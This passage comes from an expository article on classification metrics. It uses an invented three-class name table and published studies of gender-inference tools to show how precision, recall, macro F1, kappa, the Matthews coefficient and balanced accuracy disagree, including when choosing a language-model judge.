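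The recalls can be used to estimate the reliability of the male and female labels more closely. GPT-3.5 missed 2,747 neutral names in the balanced American set. If it kept to the three permitted answers, it must have labelled all of them male or female. In that case, given the number of names it labelled correctly, the combined precision of its male and female labels was between 66.3% and 69.2%. About a third of those labels were therefore wrong in this test set, even though recall was 91.6% for male names and 96.7% for female names.

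### Which way a classifier leans

With two classes, precision and recall also show which label a classifier overuses, but it is easy to mistake one label for the other. *Inferring Gender from Author Names with Local LLMs* (Herrero Solana, González-Salmón and Robinson García, 2026) tested 25 language models on nearly 200,000 names from 195 countries, taken from the public database Wikidata. Researchers can run these models on their own computers instead of paying for a commercial name tool. The models come from seven families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and have between 270 million and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

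The best models reached an F1 above 0.93 for both men and women. Results became acceptable at around 7 billion parameters and improved little beyond 12 to 14 billion. Herrero Solana and colleagues recommend Mistral-Nemo-12b as the best balance of accuracy, computing requirements and equal treatment of the genders. With an F1 of 0.93, precision and recall must both be at least 86.9%, but they can still differ by about 13 points.

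All the models had higher precision for men and higher recall for women. Ordinarily, this pattern fits models that label few women male and more men female. The researchers instead take it as a sign that the models tend to classify ambiguous names as male. But labeling a woman male lowers the precision for men and the recall for women, so a model that often did this would score badly on the two measures that are high here.

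This holds for any class sizes, provided that the models label every name. If there are at least as many men as women, the higher recall for women is enough to prove it, because a lower error rate on a group of the same size or smaller means fewer errors. If there are more women, the models also produce more correct "female" labels than correct "male" ones, so precision can be higher for men only if the models mislabel fewer women than men. If the models leave some names unlabelled, an exception is possible, but only if men outnumber women in the data and the models leave a larger fraction of the men unlabelled.

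The invented table shows the same pattern when the neutral row is left out. Precision is then 94.7% for male names and 94.2% for female names, while recall is 93.8% and 94.4%. The classifier leans very slightly towards "female", labelling 28 male names female and 25 female names male. But it labels 20 neutral names male and only 14 female. Including the neutral row lowers male precision to 90.9%, below the 91.5% for female names. A tendency to label neutral names male therefore lowers precision for male names, and a test set without neutral names does not show this.

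The paper's precision and recall may instead be swapped, which happens when someone reads a confusion matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. The Stack Overflow study by Amendola and colleagues has a similar mix-up. Higher recall for men and higher precision for women would fit the claim about ambiguous names. Sebo and colleagues avoid the difficulty by reporting a separate measure of whether a tool assigns one gender too often. A swap would matter to anyone who uses the models to count women among authors, because when every name gets a label, the models find too many women if the scores are correct as reported and too few if they are swapped.

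## When a system cannot output the third label

Many gender tools can return only "male" or "female", so they misclassify every item in a third class, such as "neutral". Their recall for that class is zero and their precision is undefined. A three-label classifier that never outputs "neutral" has the same scores, but more training data or a different threshold might improve them. Tuning can't help a tool that lacks the label.

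Suppose the classifier in the invented table loses its neutral label. To keep things simple, assume that it now gets right the four male and female names it used to call neutral, and that the six neutral names it used to recognise split evenly between the other two labels:

| True class | Predicted male | Predicted female | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Male | 452 | 28 | 480 |
| Female | 25 | 455 | 480 |
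| Neutral | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

What accuracy this classifier has depends on what happens to the 40 neutral names.

### Drop, count as wrong, or report separately

If the evaluator drops the neutral names, accuracy is 907 out of 960, or 94.5%. Recall for male and female names stays the same, but precision rises from 90.4% to 94.8% for male names and from 91.0% to 94.2% for female names. The results then don't show that neutral names exist. Dropping them can also reverse a comparison between papers. On all 1,000 names, the original three-label classifier scores 90.9% and the two-label version scores 90.7%, but the two-label version looks better if its paper reports 94.5%.

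Dropping the neutral names makes sense if the question is how well a tool separates male names from female ones. But users can't drop them from their own lists without knowing which names are neutral, and the tool can't identify those.

If the neutral names count as wrong, accuracy is 90.7%. In general,

accuracy on all items = (1 − share of the missing class) × accuracy on the rest

The lower figure is the right one for someone with a mixed list and the same class shares, but it combines errors that better training could fix with errors that it couldn't.

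The third option, and the best default, is to report 94.5% for the 960 male and female names and add that the system labeled 23 of the 40 neutral names male and 17 female. This takes one more sentence and lets readers work out both of the other figures.

Giving a class a row of dashes in the results table is better than leaving it out. *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (2025) had no training passages coded "Non-binary", but its table keeps a row for that class, with a dash in every column.

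Dropping unclassified cases can also distort the data that remain. *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact* (2025) used Genderize.io, which returns two genders and assigned one to 93.05% of authors. The researchers removed the other authors but kept a paper if at least two of its authors remained. A paper by two men and one author of undetermined gender is therefore treated as the work of two men. If the third author is a woman, the study misclassifies a mixed team as all-male.

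### Tools that answer "unknown"

Some tools can decline to answer. Coverage is the share of items that get an answer, and as *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) explains, a classifier can give up coverage in exchange for fewer errors. An error rate among answered items therefore means little without the coverage:

share of items labelled correctly = coverage × accuracy among answered items

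*Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* tested five tools on 5,779 names, and their ranking depends on whether unanswered names count as errors. Gender-guesser had the lowest error rate on the names it answered, 2.6%, but it left 20.1% of all names unanswered. In total, 22.2% of names had no correct label, the worst result of the five. Gender API was wrong on 5.0% of the names it answered but left only 3.0% unanswered, so 7.9% had no correct label.

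The benchmark also includes a weighted error rate, in which an unanswered name counts as some fraction of a wrong one. On the published counts, gender-guesser beats Gender API only when that fraction is below about 0.11, so a user would prefer gender-guesser on this measure only if they considered a wrong label more than about nine times as bad as a missing one. *Performance of gender detection tools* (Sebo, 2021) reports the wrong answers, the missing answers and their total for four tools on the names of 6,131 physicians, so readers can choose their own weighting.

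Coverage can also differ sharply between groups, as the first section showed for gender-guesser. The benchmark's error rates by name origin imply that the tool covers about 94% of European names and 52% of Asian ones. It gave no answer for nearly half of the Asian names, and its low error rate of 6.4% on the rest leaves these out.

*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), a study of image classifiers, measures this with a coverage gap, which is overall coverage minus the coverage of the least-answered group. For gender-guesser the gap is about 28 points. The study also leaves a group's error rate blank when the model answered fewer than 25 of its images. By that rule, the 40 neutral names in the invented table would get no error rate if their coverage fell below 62.5%. Letting a model abstain can widen the accuracy differences between groups, according to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), because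 uncertainty tends to concentrate in groups with little data.

When a tool has no label for a class, "unknown" is still not a correct answer, but it does less damage than "male" or "female". At best, a two-label tool would answer "unknown" for all 40 neutral names in the invented set and for no others. Its coverage would be 96% and its accuracy among answered names would be 94.5%, but its neutral recall would still be zero. To show this, a paper would have to report the number of unknowns separately for each true class.

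### Three text tools on Reddit and Tumblr

The audit of text tools by Jaiswal and colleagues has nearly all of these problems. Its Reddit data contain 240,000 comments by men, 240,000 by women and 180,000 by non-binary people, from 12 forums. Its Tumblr data contain 343,000 posts by men, 704,000 by women and 1.01 million by non-binary bloggers. Most of the Reddit labels come from the forum, so a tool that correctly answers "female" for a woman's comment in a men's forum is marked wrong.

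None of the three tools has a non-binary label. These are their recalls for the other two classes, in percent:

| Tool | Men, Reddit | Women, Reddit | Men, Tumblr | Women, Tumblr |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| uClassify | 13.4 | 95.1 | 15.5 | 88.8 |
| Readable | 41.0 | 54.7 | 36.9 | 46.2 |
| HackerFactor | 55.2 | 58.5 | 42.8 | 54.4 |

uClassify calls almost everyone female. The paper gives its overall accuracy as 54.2% on Reddit and 52.2% on Tumblr. The Reddit figure is sound because there are as many comments by men as by women. The Tumblr figure is the plain mean of 15.5% and 88.8%, although women wrote twice as many of the posts. Weighted by the number of posts, accuracy is about 65%.

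The published precision shows that the tool ran on the unequal data. With those post counts, uClassify gave about 53,000 correct "male" answers and 79,000 wrong ones, a precision of 40.3%, which matches the paper. So 52.2% is not the overall accuracy. But the corrected figure still makes the tool look better than it is, because a rule that always answers "female" would score 67%.

The paper's remark that the tools do worse than a coin toss on Tumblr results from the same averaging. The tools' mean on Tumblr is 47.5% by the paper's method but about 53% when the posts are weighted correctly.

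All these figures leave out the non-binary writers. If their comments count as wrong, uClassify's accuracy falls to 39.5% on Reddit and 33.0% on Tumblr.

Jaiswal and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 500 comments per gender from each platform, mainly to include ChatGPT, which was too expensive to run on everything. Here the published totals switch between two denominators:

| Tool and platform | Published total | Mean of two recalls | Mean of three, non-binary at zero |
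|---|---:|---:|---:|
| uClassify, Reddit | 55.1 | 55.1 | 36.7 |
| uClassify, Tumblr | 35.2 | 52.8 | 35.2 |
| Readable, Reddit | 30.8 | 46.2 | 30.8 |
| Readable, Tumblr | 26.4 | 39.6 | 26.4 |
| HackerFactor, Reddit | 56.3 | 56.3 | 37.5 |
| HackerFactor, Tumblr | 50.8 | 50.8 | 33.9 |

uClassify appears to lose 20 points between Reddit and Tumblr, but its two recalls barely change. On Tumblr, HackerFactor appears to beat uClassify by more than 15 points, yet on either consistent basis uClassify is slightly ahead. ChatGPT's total of 39.7% on Tumblr covers all three classes. It looks much worse than HackerFactor's 50.8% but is better than the comparable 33.9%.

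### Where the non-binary writers' comments went

uClassify labelled more than 91% of the non-binary writers' comments female on both platforms. Readable labelled more than 47% female. HackerFactor labelled about 51% male on Reddit and about 54% female on Tumblr, and answered "unknown" less than 2% of the time. (The paper's list of conclusions has HackerFactor's two platforms the wrong way round.)

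On Reddit, uClassify labelled 86.6% of men's comments, 95.1% of women's and about 91% of non-binary writers' as female. The non-binary rate falls between the other two, so it doesn't support Jaiswal and colleagues' conclusion that the tools reinforce a belief that non-binary people are effeminate. On Tumblr, the non-binary rate is slightly higher than the rate for either men or women, which is weak evidence for their conclusion.

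HackerFactor's results fit it even less well. On Reddit, the tool labelled non-binary writers male more often than it did women. On Tumblr, the published precision implies that it labelled about 56% of the men's posts female, compared with 54% of the women's, so its labels there are almost unrelated to the writer's gender. The main harm to non-binary writers is that all three tools misclassify them every time, whichever label the tools assign more often.

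### Adding the missing label

Jaiswal and colleagues then trained BERT to predict three labels, using 70% of the comments for training and 20% for testing. On Reddit, its accuracy was 84.4% and its recall for non-binary writers was 93%. On Tumblr, its accuracy was 67.1% and its recall for non-binary writers was 66%. So a missing label is easy to add when the training data contain the class.

The gains did not carry over to the other platform. The model trained on Reddit scored 37% on Tumblr, and the one trained on Tumblr about 38% on Reddit. With these class sizes, always answering "male" would score 36%. The Tumblr model recognised 75% of the non-binary comments on Reddit, but it got about three quarters of the men's and women's comments wrong.

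The researchers attribute the collapse to differences in language between the platforms. The model may instead have learned topics. The non-binary comments on Reddit come from seven forums about being non-binary, and the paper's example is a comment about which pronouns people may use. A model can label that comment correctly from its topic, without learning how non-binary people write. ChatGPT's results fit this explanation. Without any training on these labels, it recognised 87.8% of the non-binary comments on Reddit but only 48.2% on Tumblr, where the labels come from profiles and a post can be about anything.

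The model may also have learned to recognise individual writers. The 230 male bloggers on Tumblr wrote almost 1,500 posts each, and the paper describes a split by comment, not by author, so the same blogger could appear in both the training and the test data. Separating these explanations would require testing the model on new writers in forums unrelated to gender.

Training the Tumblr model on another 5,000 Reddit comments per gender raised its score on Reddit to 77% overall and 90% for non-binary writers. But in the smaller test, the retrained model recognised only 40.6% of non-binary writers' posts on Tumblr, the source of its original training data.

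Offering a label doesn't mean that a model will use it, either. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) asked a vision model, InternVL2-8B, to label people in generated images as female, male, nonbinary or unclear. It chose "nonbinary" for 332 of 5,675,715 people, about one in 17,000. Recall can't be computed here because generated people have no gender identity, but the count shows how rarely a model may choose a label that it could return. The researchers also looked at a sample of images in which the model had found no clear gender, and these mostly showed people who were blurred, far away or partly hidden, so "unclear" was no substitute for "nonbinary".

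### Faces and voices

*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) examined ten commercial image analysis services. Eight classified gender, all with exactly two categories. The study then ran four of the services on 2,450 Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags that people had put on their own posts.

Average recall was 98.3% for #woman, 97.6% for #man, 87.3% for #transwoman and 70.5% for #transman. For #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary, the researchers set it to 0% without needing to count, because no service could return a correct answer. (Their results table has dashes in that row, but zero is the right value, since there were 350 photographs for each hashtag.)

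The same four services therefore have an average accuracy of 98% on the first two hashtags, 88% on the first four and 51% on all seven. Each figure is correct for its own set of photographs. The 51% figure depends heavily on the dataset's design, because three of the seven equal groups have no matching label, a far larger share than in the general population. The gap between #man and #transman is a separate failure, because the services could output the correct label but still missed almost 30% of the trans men.

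Scoring a system at zero on the classes it cannot output assumes that its output is a claim about identity. Clarifai, one of the services, called its category "gender appearance" and returned "masculine" or "feminine". A non-binary person may well look feminine to most people, so "feminine" could describe their appearance correctly without matching their identity. The hashtags record only identity, and they overlap, since some people who post under #transman are also non-binary.

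When the test data also lack the third class, the results don't include even a row of zeros for it. Ellis, Goetze and Christensen (2023), in *Moving towards non-binary gender Identification via analysis of system errors*, rebuilt a voice classifier that scored 99.29% on recordings labelled only male or female. They played the 408 clips it had misclassified, along with 100 correct ones, to 18 listeners, who placed each voice on a scale from male to female and rated their confidence. Some listeners put a voice at or near the midpoint with high confidence. The confidence slider moved down automatically as the rating approached the middle, so they had to choose high confidence deliberately.

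This is evidence about how voices sound, and the speakers' identities remain unknown. It also doesn't explain most of the classifier's errors. On the misclassified clips, 94.5% of the listeners' ratings agreed with the original label, so people usually found those voices easy to classify.

### Whether to infer gender at all

Many critics object to gender classification itself, not just to the missing label. Scheuerman and colleagues argue that gender is something a person holds internally, so a camera cannot detect it, and a longer list of labels would still rest on appearance. They ask designers to consider dropping gender classification altogether. A makeup advertiser, for instance, would be better served by a label for makeup. They also warn that a system trained to recognise trans people could expose them to people who want to harm them. This is a strong argument against simply adding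 a third label to a commercial product, since higher recall for a vulnerable group also makes its members easier to find.

Gautam and colleagues make a similar case in their review of names, described in the first section. According to *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026), they find it unacceptable to assign genders to real people from their names. They are more accepting of research on perceived gender, such as experiments in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. These experiments test how a reader perceives the name, so the applicant's identity is irrelevant.

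The usual reply is that audits of whole populations need some estimate. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* agrees that asking people is more ethical and more accurate, but considers automated methods unavoidable in large studies of historical publications, whose authors nobody can survey. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* defends its labels for computer science faculty as describing the population, not any individual, and adds that much discrimination depends on how others perceive a person.

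That reply is persuasive for differences between women and men if the researchers have measured the tool's errors. Without such estimates, it would be much harder to show that women are under-represented among authors. But the reply doesn't hold for non-binary people. Random errors in individual labels can partly cancel out in a large sample, but a tool with no non-binary label will count zero non-binary people however large the sample is.

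"Unavoidable" is also too strong when the people are alive and reachable. The faculty study sent a survey to all 5,670 people in its census and received 820 replies. Those who replied may differ from those who didn't, which could bias the results. Still, 15 respondents identified as non-binary, and the study's own labelling method mislabelled all of them.

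## Averages over classes and how they disagree

Recall, precision and F1 for each of three classes make nine scores, too many to rank systems by, so most papers average them, but in different ways. On the invented table, the common averages range from 51.0% to 90.9%, and most of that spread comes from how much weight each average gives the 40 neutral names.

A macro average is the plain mean of a per-class score:

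macro recall = (93.8% + 94.4% + 15.0%) / 3 = 67.7%

macro precision = (90.9% + 91.5% + 60.0%) / 3 = 80.8%

macro F1 = (92.3% + 92.9% + 24.0%) / 3 = 69.7%

Many papers call macro recall "balanced accuracy". Opitz interprets it as the chance that the classifier correctly labels an item drawn at random from a randomly chosen class. Macro recall is also the accuracy the classifier would have if all classes were the same size.

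Some papers use the name "macro F1" for a different quantity, the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall. Here it is called the F1 of averages:

F1 of averages = 2 × 80.8% × 67.7% / (80.8% + 67.7%) = 73.7%

Weighted F1 multiplies each class's F1 by its class share, so the neutral class counts for 4% of the result:

weighted F1 = 0.48 × 92.3% + 0.48 × 92.9% + 0.04 × 24.0% = 89.9%

The geometric mean of the recalls is the cube root of their product, 51.0%. It puts more weight on low values than the plain mean does, and it is zero if the classifier misses every example of a class.

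Micro F1 pools the counts from all classes. Here it equals overall accuracy, 909 / (909 + 91) = 90.9%, because each of the 91 mistakes is a miss for one class and a false alarm for another. Pooling only the male and female classes instead gives a micro F1 of 92.6%, so a micro F1 that differs from accuracy suggests that the calculation leaves out a class.

A useful test of these averages is to remove the neutral label altogether, as in the two-label version of the classifier from the previous section:

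| Average | Invented table | Neutral label removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overall accuracy (micro F1) | 90.9% | 90.7% |
| Weighted F1 | 89.9% | 88.8% |
| Macro precision | 80.8% | 60.5% |
| F1 of averages | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Macro F1 | 69.7% | 61.7% |
| Macro recall | 67.7% | 63.0% |
| Geometric mean of recalls | 51.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy and weighted F1 barely change. Macro recall falls by less than five points because the original classifier already missed 85% of the neutral names. Macro precision is 60.5% if the program counts the unused label's undefined precision as zero. If the program instead drops that class from the mean, macro precision rises to 90.7%, and the classifier appears to have improved even though it no longer predicts one of the labels.

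### Two formulas for macro F1

Opitz and Burst (2019) worked out how far apart the two formulas can be in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*. The F1 of averages is never lower than the mean of the per-class F1 scores, and the two are equal only if precision equals recall in every class. With an even number of classes, the gap can get arbitrarily close to 0.5. With an odd number n, the limit is 0.5 − 1/(2n²), which is 0.44 for three classes.

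One of their examples has two classes and 10,200 items, and the classifier labels only 100 items in each class correctly. If the 10,000 mistakes are split evenly between the classes, the mean of the F1 scores and the F1 of averages, which is computed from mean precision and mean recall, are both 2.0%. If all the mistakes are items of one class labeled as the other, the mean of the F1 scores is still 2.0%, but the F1 of averages is 50.5%. One class then has perfect recall and almost no precision, and the other has the reverse. Averaging precision and recall separately lets the perfect score in one class offset the near-zero score in the other.

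Gaps this large require very lopsided errors. The formulas differ by four points in the invented table because neutral precision is four times neutral recall. In Opitz and Burst's simulations, which had milder imbalance, the formulas differed by up to about two points.

The formulas can also rank two classifiers differently. Suppose the classifier in the invented table becomes so cautious that it uses the neutral label once, correctly. Assume that it now gets right the four male and female names it used to call neutral, and labels the five neutral names it no longer recognises male or female:

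| Correct neutral labels | All neutral labels | Macro F1 | F1 of averages |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 10 | 69.7% | 73.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 63.4% | 76.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 61.7% | 61.7% |

The cautious classifier finds only one of the 40 neutral names, yet its F1 of averages goes up. If it missed that name too, the score would drop by 14 points. A metric that depends this heavily on a single name is a poor choice for a rare class. Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of the per-class F1 scores and ask authors to at least say which formula they used.

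### Kappa and the Matthews coefficient

Two other popular scores adjust accuracy for lucky guesses. Cohen's kappa compares it with the agreement to expect if the classifier assigned its labels at random, in the same proportions as before. In the invented table, this chance agreement is

0.48 × 0.495 + 0.48 × 0.495 + 0.04 × 0.010 = 0.476

and kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the classifier covers:

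kappa = (0.909 − 0.476) / (1 − 0.476) = 0.826

The Matthews correlation coefficient has the same numerator. With more than two classes, its denominator is the square root of (1 − sum of squared class shares) × (1 − sum of squared label shares), where a label share is the fraction of predictions with that label. The coefficient is 0.828 here. On both scales, 0 is the expected score for guessing and 1 is perfect.

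Kappa and the Matthews coefficient therefore both stay near 0.83, although the classifier finds only 15% of the neutral names. Without the neutral label, kappa is 0.821 and the Matthews coefficient is 0.824. If the classifier recognised every neutral name, both would rise only to 0.894, while macro recall would rise from 67.7% to 96.0%. The correction for chance adds little weight to the neutral class because it adjusts overall accuracy, to which that class contributes almost nothing.

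This result seems to contradict a well-known argument for the Matthews coefficient. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, argue that the coefficient is high only if a classifier does well in all four cells of a two-class confusion matrix. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, add that a high coefficient guarantees high recall for both classes and high precision for both labels. They argue that high balanced accuracy guarantees only three of those four, and high accuracy or F1 only two.

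In one example, a disease affects 101 people out of 100,001. A test finds 100 of the 101 and wrongly flags 5,000 healthy people. Balanced accuracy is 97%, but only 2% of the people with a positive result are ill. The Matthews coefficient is 0.14, which better reflects how unreliable a positive result is.

The guarantee holds only for two classes. If the task is just to separate neutral names from all others, the Matthews coefficient for the invented table is 0.287, which makes the failure obvious. The three-class version has no such guarantee, because two large, easy classes can produce a high score by themselves.

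Tamura, Itaya and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass Classification*, define a macro-averaged coefficient in which a low score on one class shows more clearly. It is the plain mean of the one-versus-rest coefficients, which for the invented table is (0.850 + 0.862 + 0.287) / 3 = 0.667. They also describe a micro-averaged version that depends only on accuracy and the number of classes, and would be 0.864 here. They advise against it because it loses the advantages of the original coefficient. A "Matthews coefficient" reported for three classes could thus be 0.864, 0.828 or 0.667 for the same predictions.

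Chicco and colleagues also concede that the coefficient is unsuitable for comparing results across data sets with different class shares. A classifier with 70% recall on both classes scores 0.4 on a balanced test set. A classifier with 80% recall on both classes scores only 0.3 when the positive class makes up 5% of the items, although it is better on both classes. For such comparisons, they recommend a score equivalent to balanced accuracy.

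### Opitz's five properties

Opitz sorts the metrics by five properties, which explain most of the disagreements above:

- Monotonicity: another correct prediction never lowers the score, and another mistake never raises it.
- Class sensitivity: the score can depend on which classes the correct predictions and mistakes involve, as well as on how many there are.
- Class decomposability: the score is an unweighted mean of one score per class. Geometric and harmonic means also qualify.
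- Prevalence invariance: the score stays the same when class sizes change but the error rates within each class do not.
- Chance correction: the number of classes alone sets an upper limit on what random guessing can be expected to score.

| Metric | Monotonic | Class-sensitive | Decomposable | Prevalence-invariant | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | yes | no | no | no | no |
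| Macro recall | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Geometric mean of recalls | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Macro precision | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Macro F1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| F1 of averages | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Weighted F1 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Kappa | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Matthews coefficient | no | yes | no | no | yes |

Kappa and the Matthews coefficient can fail monotonicity, because they can rise when a classifier makes additional mistakes. Take a list of 970 male, 15 female and 15 neutral names. The classifier gets 950 of the male names right and labels 10 of the others female and 10 neutral. It gets 5 of the female names and 5 of the neutral names right and labels the other 20 male. Kappa and the Matthews coefficient are both 0.318. Now add ten more neutral names, all of which the classifier labels female. Accuracy falls from 96.0%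 to 95.0%, but kappa rises to 0.356 and the Matthews coefficient to 0.357. The ten mistakes make the male class less dominant, so the agreement expected by chance falls by more than accuracy does.

Prevalence invariance is the rarest property. Multiplying the neutral row of the invented table by 12, as in Section 3, makes the classes equal in size without changing any error rate. Macro recall stays at 67.7%, and accuracy falls to the same value. Macro F1 falls from 69.7% to 60.5%, kappa from 0.826 to 0.516, and the Matthews coefficient from 0.828 to 0.569. People often choose macro F1 to treat all classes equally. It gives their F1 scores equal weight, but each F1 includes precision, which depends on the sizes of the other classes.

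Weighted F1 has only one of the five properties. Opitz found no clear reason to prefer it to accuracy, which is nearly the same here and much easier to interpret.

Macro recall has all five, but it isn't the best choice for every purpose. For example, a classifier that uses the neutral label freely finds 24 of the 40 neutral names but also labels 68 male and 68 female names neutral, nearly all of which the original classifier had right. Its macro recall is 73.5%, almost six points higher than the original's, because a neutral name counts 12 times as much as a male or female one. But its accuracy is 79.5%, over 11 points lower, and only 15% of its neutral labels are correct. Macro F1 falls from 69.7% to about 65%. Someone who wants a clean list of neutral names would prefer the original classifier, which has the higher macro F1, but someone who wants to miss as few neutral names as possible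 might prefer the new one.

### Different winners in one competition

Opitz shows how much the choice can matter with results from SemEval, an annual series of competitions in language processing. In a 2017 task, 37 systems labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral in sentiment. The organisers ranked them by macro recall, and systems A and B tied for first place. System E came fifth. These are the scores for B and E, with the Matthews coefficient multiplied by 100:

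| Score | System B | System E |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall, class 1 | 87.8 | 69.8 |
| Recall, class 2 | 51.4 | 64.0 |
| Recall, class 3 | 65.2 | 66.8 |
| Macro recall | 68.1 | 66.9 |
| Macro F1 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| Matthews coefficient | 49.2 | 47.0 |
| Accuracy | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| Weighted F1 | 65.1 | 66.4 |
| Geometric mean of recalls | 66.5 | 66.8 |

B scores higher on macro recall and the Matthews coefficient, E scores higher on accuracy, weighted F1 and the geometric mean, and they tie on macro F1. E has the highest accuracy of the eight leading systems Opitz compares.

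The published recalls and accuracies imply that class 2 contains about half of the tweets. B is therefore weak on the largest class, the reverse of the problem with neutral names. Macro recall gives that class a weight of only one third, which helps B.

Opitz suggests choosing E if the class shares in future data are uncertain. The formula for accuracy as a weighted mean of recalls supports this. If the recalls hold, E's accuracy will lie between 64.0% and 69.8% whatever the shares are, while B's could be anywhere from 51.4% to 87.8%. B is the better choice only if there is reason to expect many tweets from class 1.

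Across all 37 systems, only four pairs of metrics gave identical rankings, and the metrics in each pair are mathematically equivalent. The official ranking may have affected how much attention the systems received. The papers on A and B had 555 and 271 citations when Opitz checked, and none of the other six had more than 30. He treats this effect as speculation, since a paper can attract citations for many reasons.

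The SemEval organisers had at least chosen their metric with care. Opitz also read 42 overview papers from recent classification tasks in the series. Only 10 gave a formula for their metric. Five gave a sensible argument for choosing it, six gave a weak one, such as pointing out that the classes were imbalanced, and 31 gave none or appealed to custom. (The paper puts the five at 10.9%, probably a misprint for 11.9%, which would bring the total to 100%.)

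Macro F1 was the most common choice, but it was sometimes impossible to tell which formula the organisers had used. This hurt a competitor in at least one task. Fang, Fang and Nguyen, who entered in 2023, reported that they trained and validated their model without knowing that the organisers calculated macro F1 from the averages of precision and recall.

### Choosing a language model as a judge

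Opitz does not recommend one metric for all purposes, but Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend one for choosing a language model to act as a judge. Developers often use such a judge to decide, for example, whether each of another model's answers breaks a safety rule. They then compare models by the share of answers that the judge flags. To choose between judges, they test each one on a "golden set" of answers that people have already labelled. Collot and colleagues argue that developers should pick the judge with the highest balanced accuracy on this set.

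Their argument starts from the way a judge distorts a rate. If a fraction x of a model's answers break the rule, the judge flags

y = recall × x + false alarm rate × (1 − x)

If the true rates of two models differ by some amount, the measured rates differ by

measured difference = (recall − false alarm rate) × true difference

The factor in brackets, called Youden's J, is the slope of the line that links true and measured rates. With two classes, balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so both rank judges in the same order. A perfect judge has a J of 1 and reproduces the true difference between models, while a judge with a J of 0.5 halves it. If J is negative, the judge ranks the models in reverse order.

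The same reasoning applies if a researcher runs the classifier from the invented table on birth registers from two cities to compare their shares of neutral names. The slope for the neutral class is 0.150 − 0.004 = 0.146, so a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as a difference of about 1.5 points.

Collot and colleagues illustrate the argument with a golden set of 1,000 answers, of which 83, or 8.3%, break the rule:

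| Score | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violations found, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Precision | 32% | 41% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| Macro F1 | 68% | 71% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Judge B has higher accuracy and macro F1 than judge A. Collot and colleagues still call B the wrong choice, because the measured difference between two models would be only 49% of the true difference with B, compared with 61% with A.

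They also ran a simulation of 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models. For each metric, they recorded how often the judge with the best score also ranked the models most accurately. This happened in 75.2% of scenarios for balanced accuracy, 70.7% for macro F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1 for the violations. Accuracy did worst when violations were very rare in the golden set.

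The simulation probably exaggerates the advantage. It drew each judge's recall and false alarm rate at random between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than guessing and would tend to rank models backwards. Balanced accuracy identifies such judges easily because they score below 50%. Developers are more likely to choose between reasonable judges, like A and B.

For that choice, the slope is only half of the problem. A known slope can be corrected: *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adjusts the measured rate using the judge's error rates, which amounts to subtracting the false alarm rate and dividing by J. The correction cannot remove random noise, and a judge with many false alarms adds more of it. To detect a given small difference between two models from independent samples, the number of answers needed is proportional to

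y × (1 − y) / J²

where y is the share of answers the judge flags. At a violation rate of 8.3%, judge A needs only about 2% fewer answers than judge B, which is practically a tie. Below a rate of about 7%, B needs fewer. The "wrong" judge is therefore about as good as the "right" one for the purpose that Collot and colleagues have in mind.

Collot and colleagues' other example counts against using J to choose a judge. Violations make up 20% of the golden set. Judge A finds 25% of them and wrongly flags 2.5% of the other answers, while judge B finds 20% and wrongly flags none. Collot and colleagues choose A because its J is 0.225 and B's is 0.20. But A flags 7% of all answers and B only 4%, so by the formula A needs about a third more answers than B to detect the same difference.

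The Matthews coefficient gives the right order in both examples. In the second, it is 0.35 for judge A and 0.41 for judge B. Chicco and colleagues show that with two classes the coefficient equals J multiplied by the square root of x(1 − x) / (y(1 − y)). The number of answers needed is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the coefficient, as long as violations are about as common in the golden set as in the models' answers. This is a good argument for using the coefficient to choose between judges in a two-class task, though the simulation did not include it. When violations are much rarer in practice than in the golden set, developers should recalculate the coefficient for the expected rate.

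All of this assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate for every model, which Collot and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption on exam questions with known answers. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its J was 0.382 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.094 for answers by Gemma 3. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the gap to 33 points. No single score for the judge, including balanced accuracy, can reveal this problem, so developers have to measure the judge's error rates separately for each model.

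### When each flagged item matters

The argument for balanced accuracy also concerns rates, not decisions about single items. Precision matters if staff review every answer the judge flags, or if the system blocks those answers automatically. In the 8.3% example, judge A finds 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation. A is the better choice only if missing a violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

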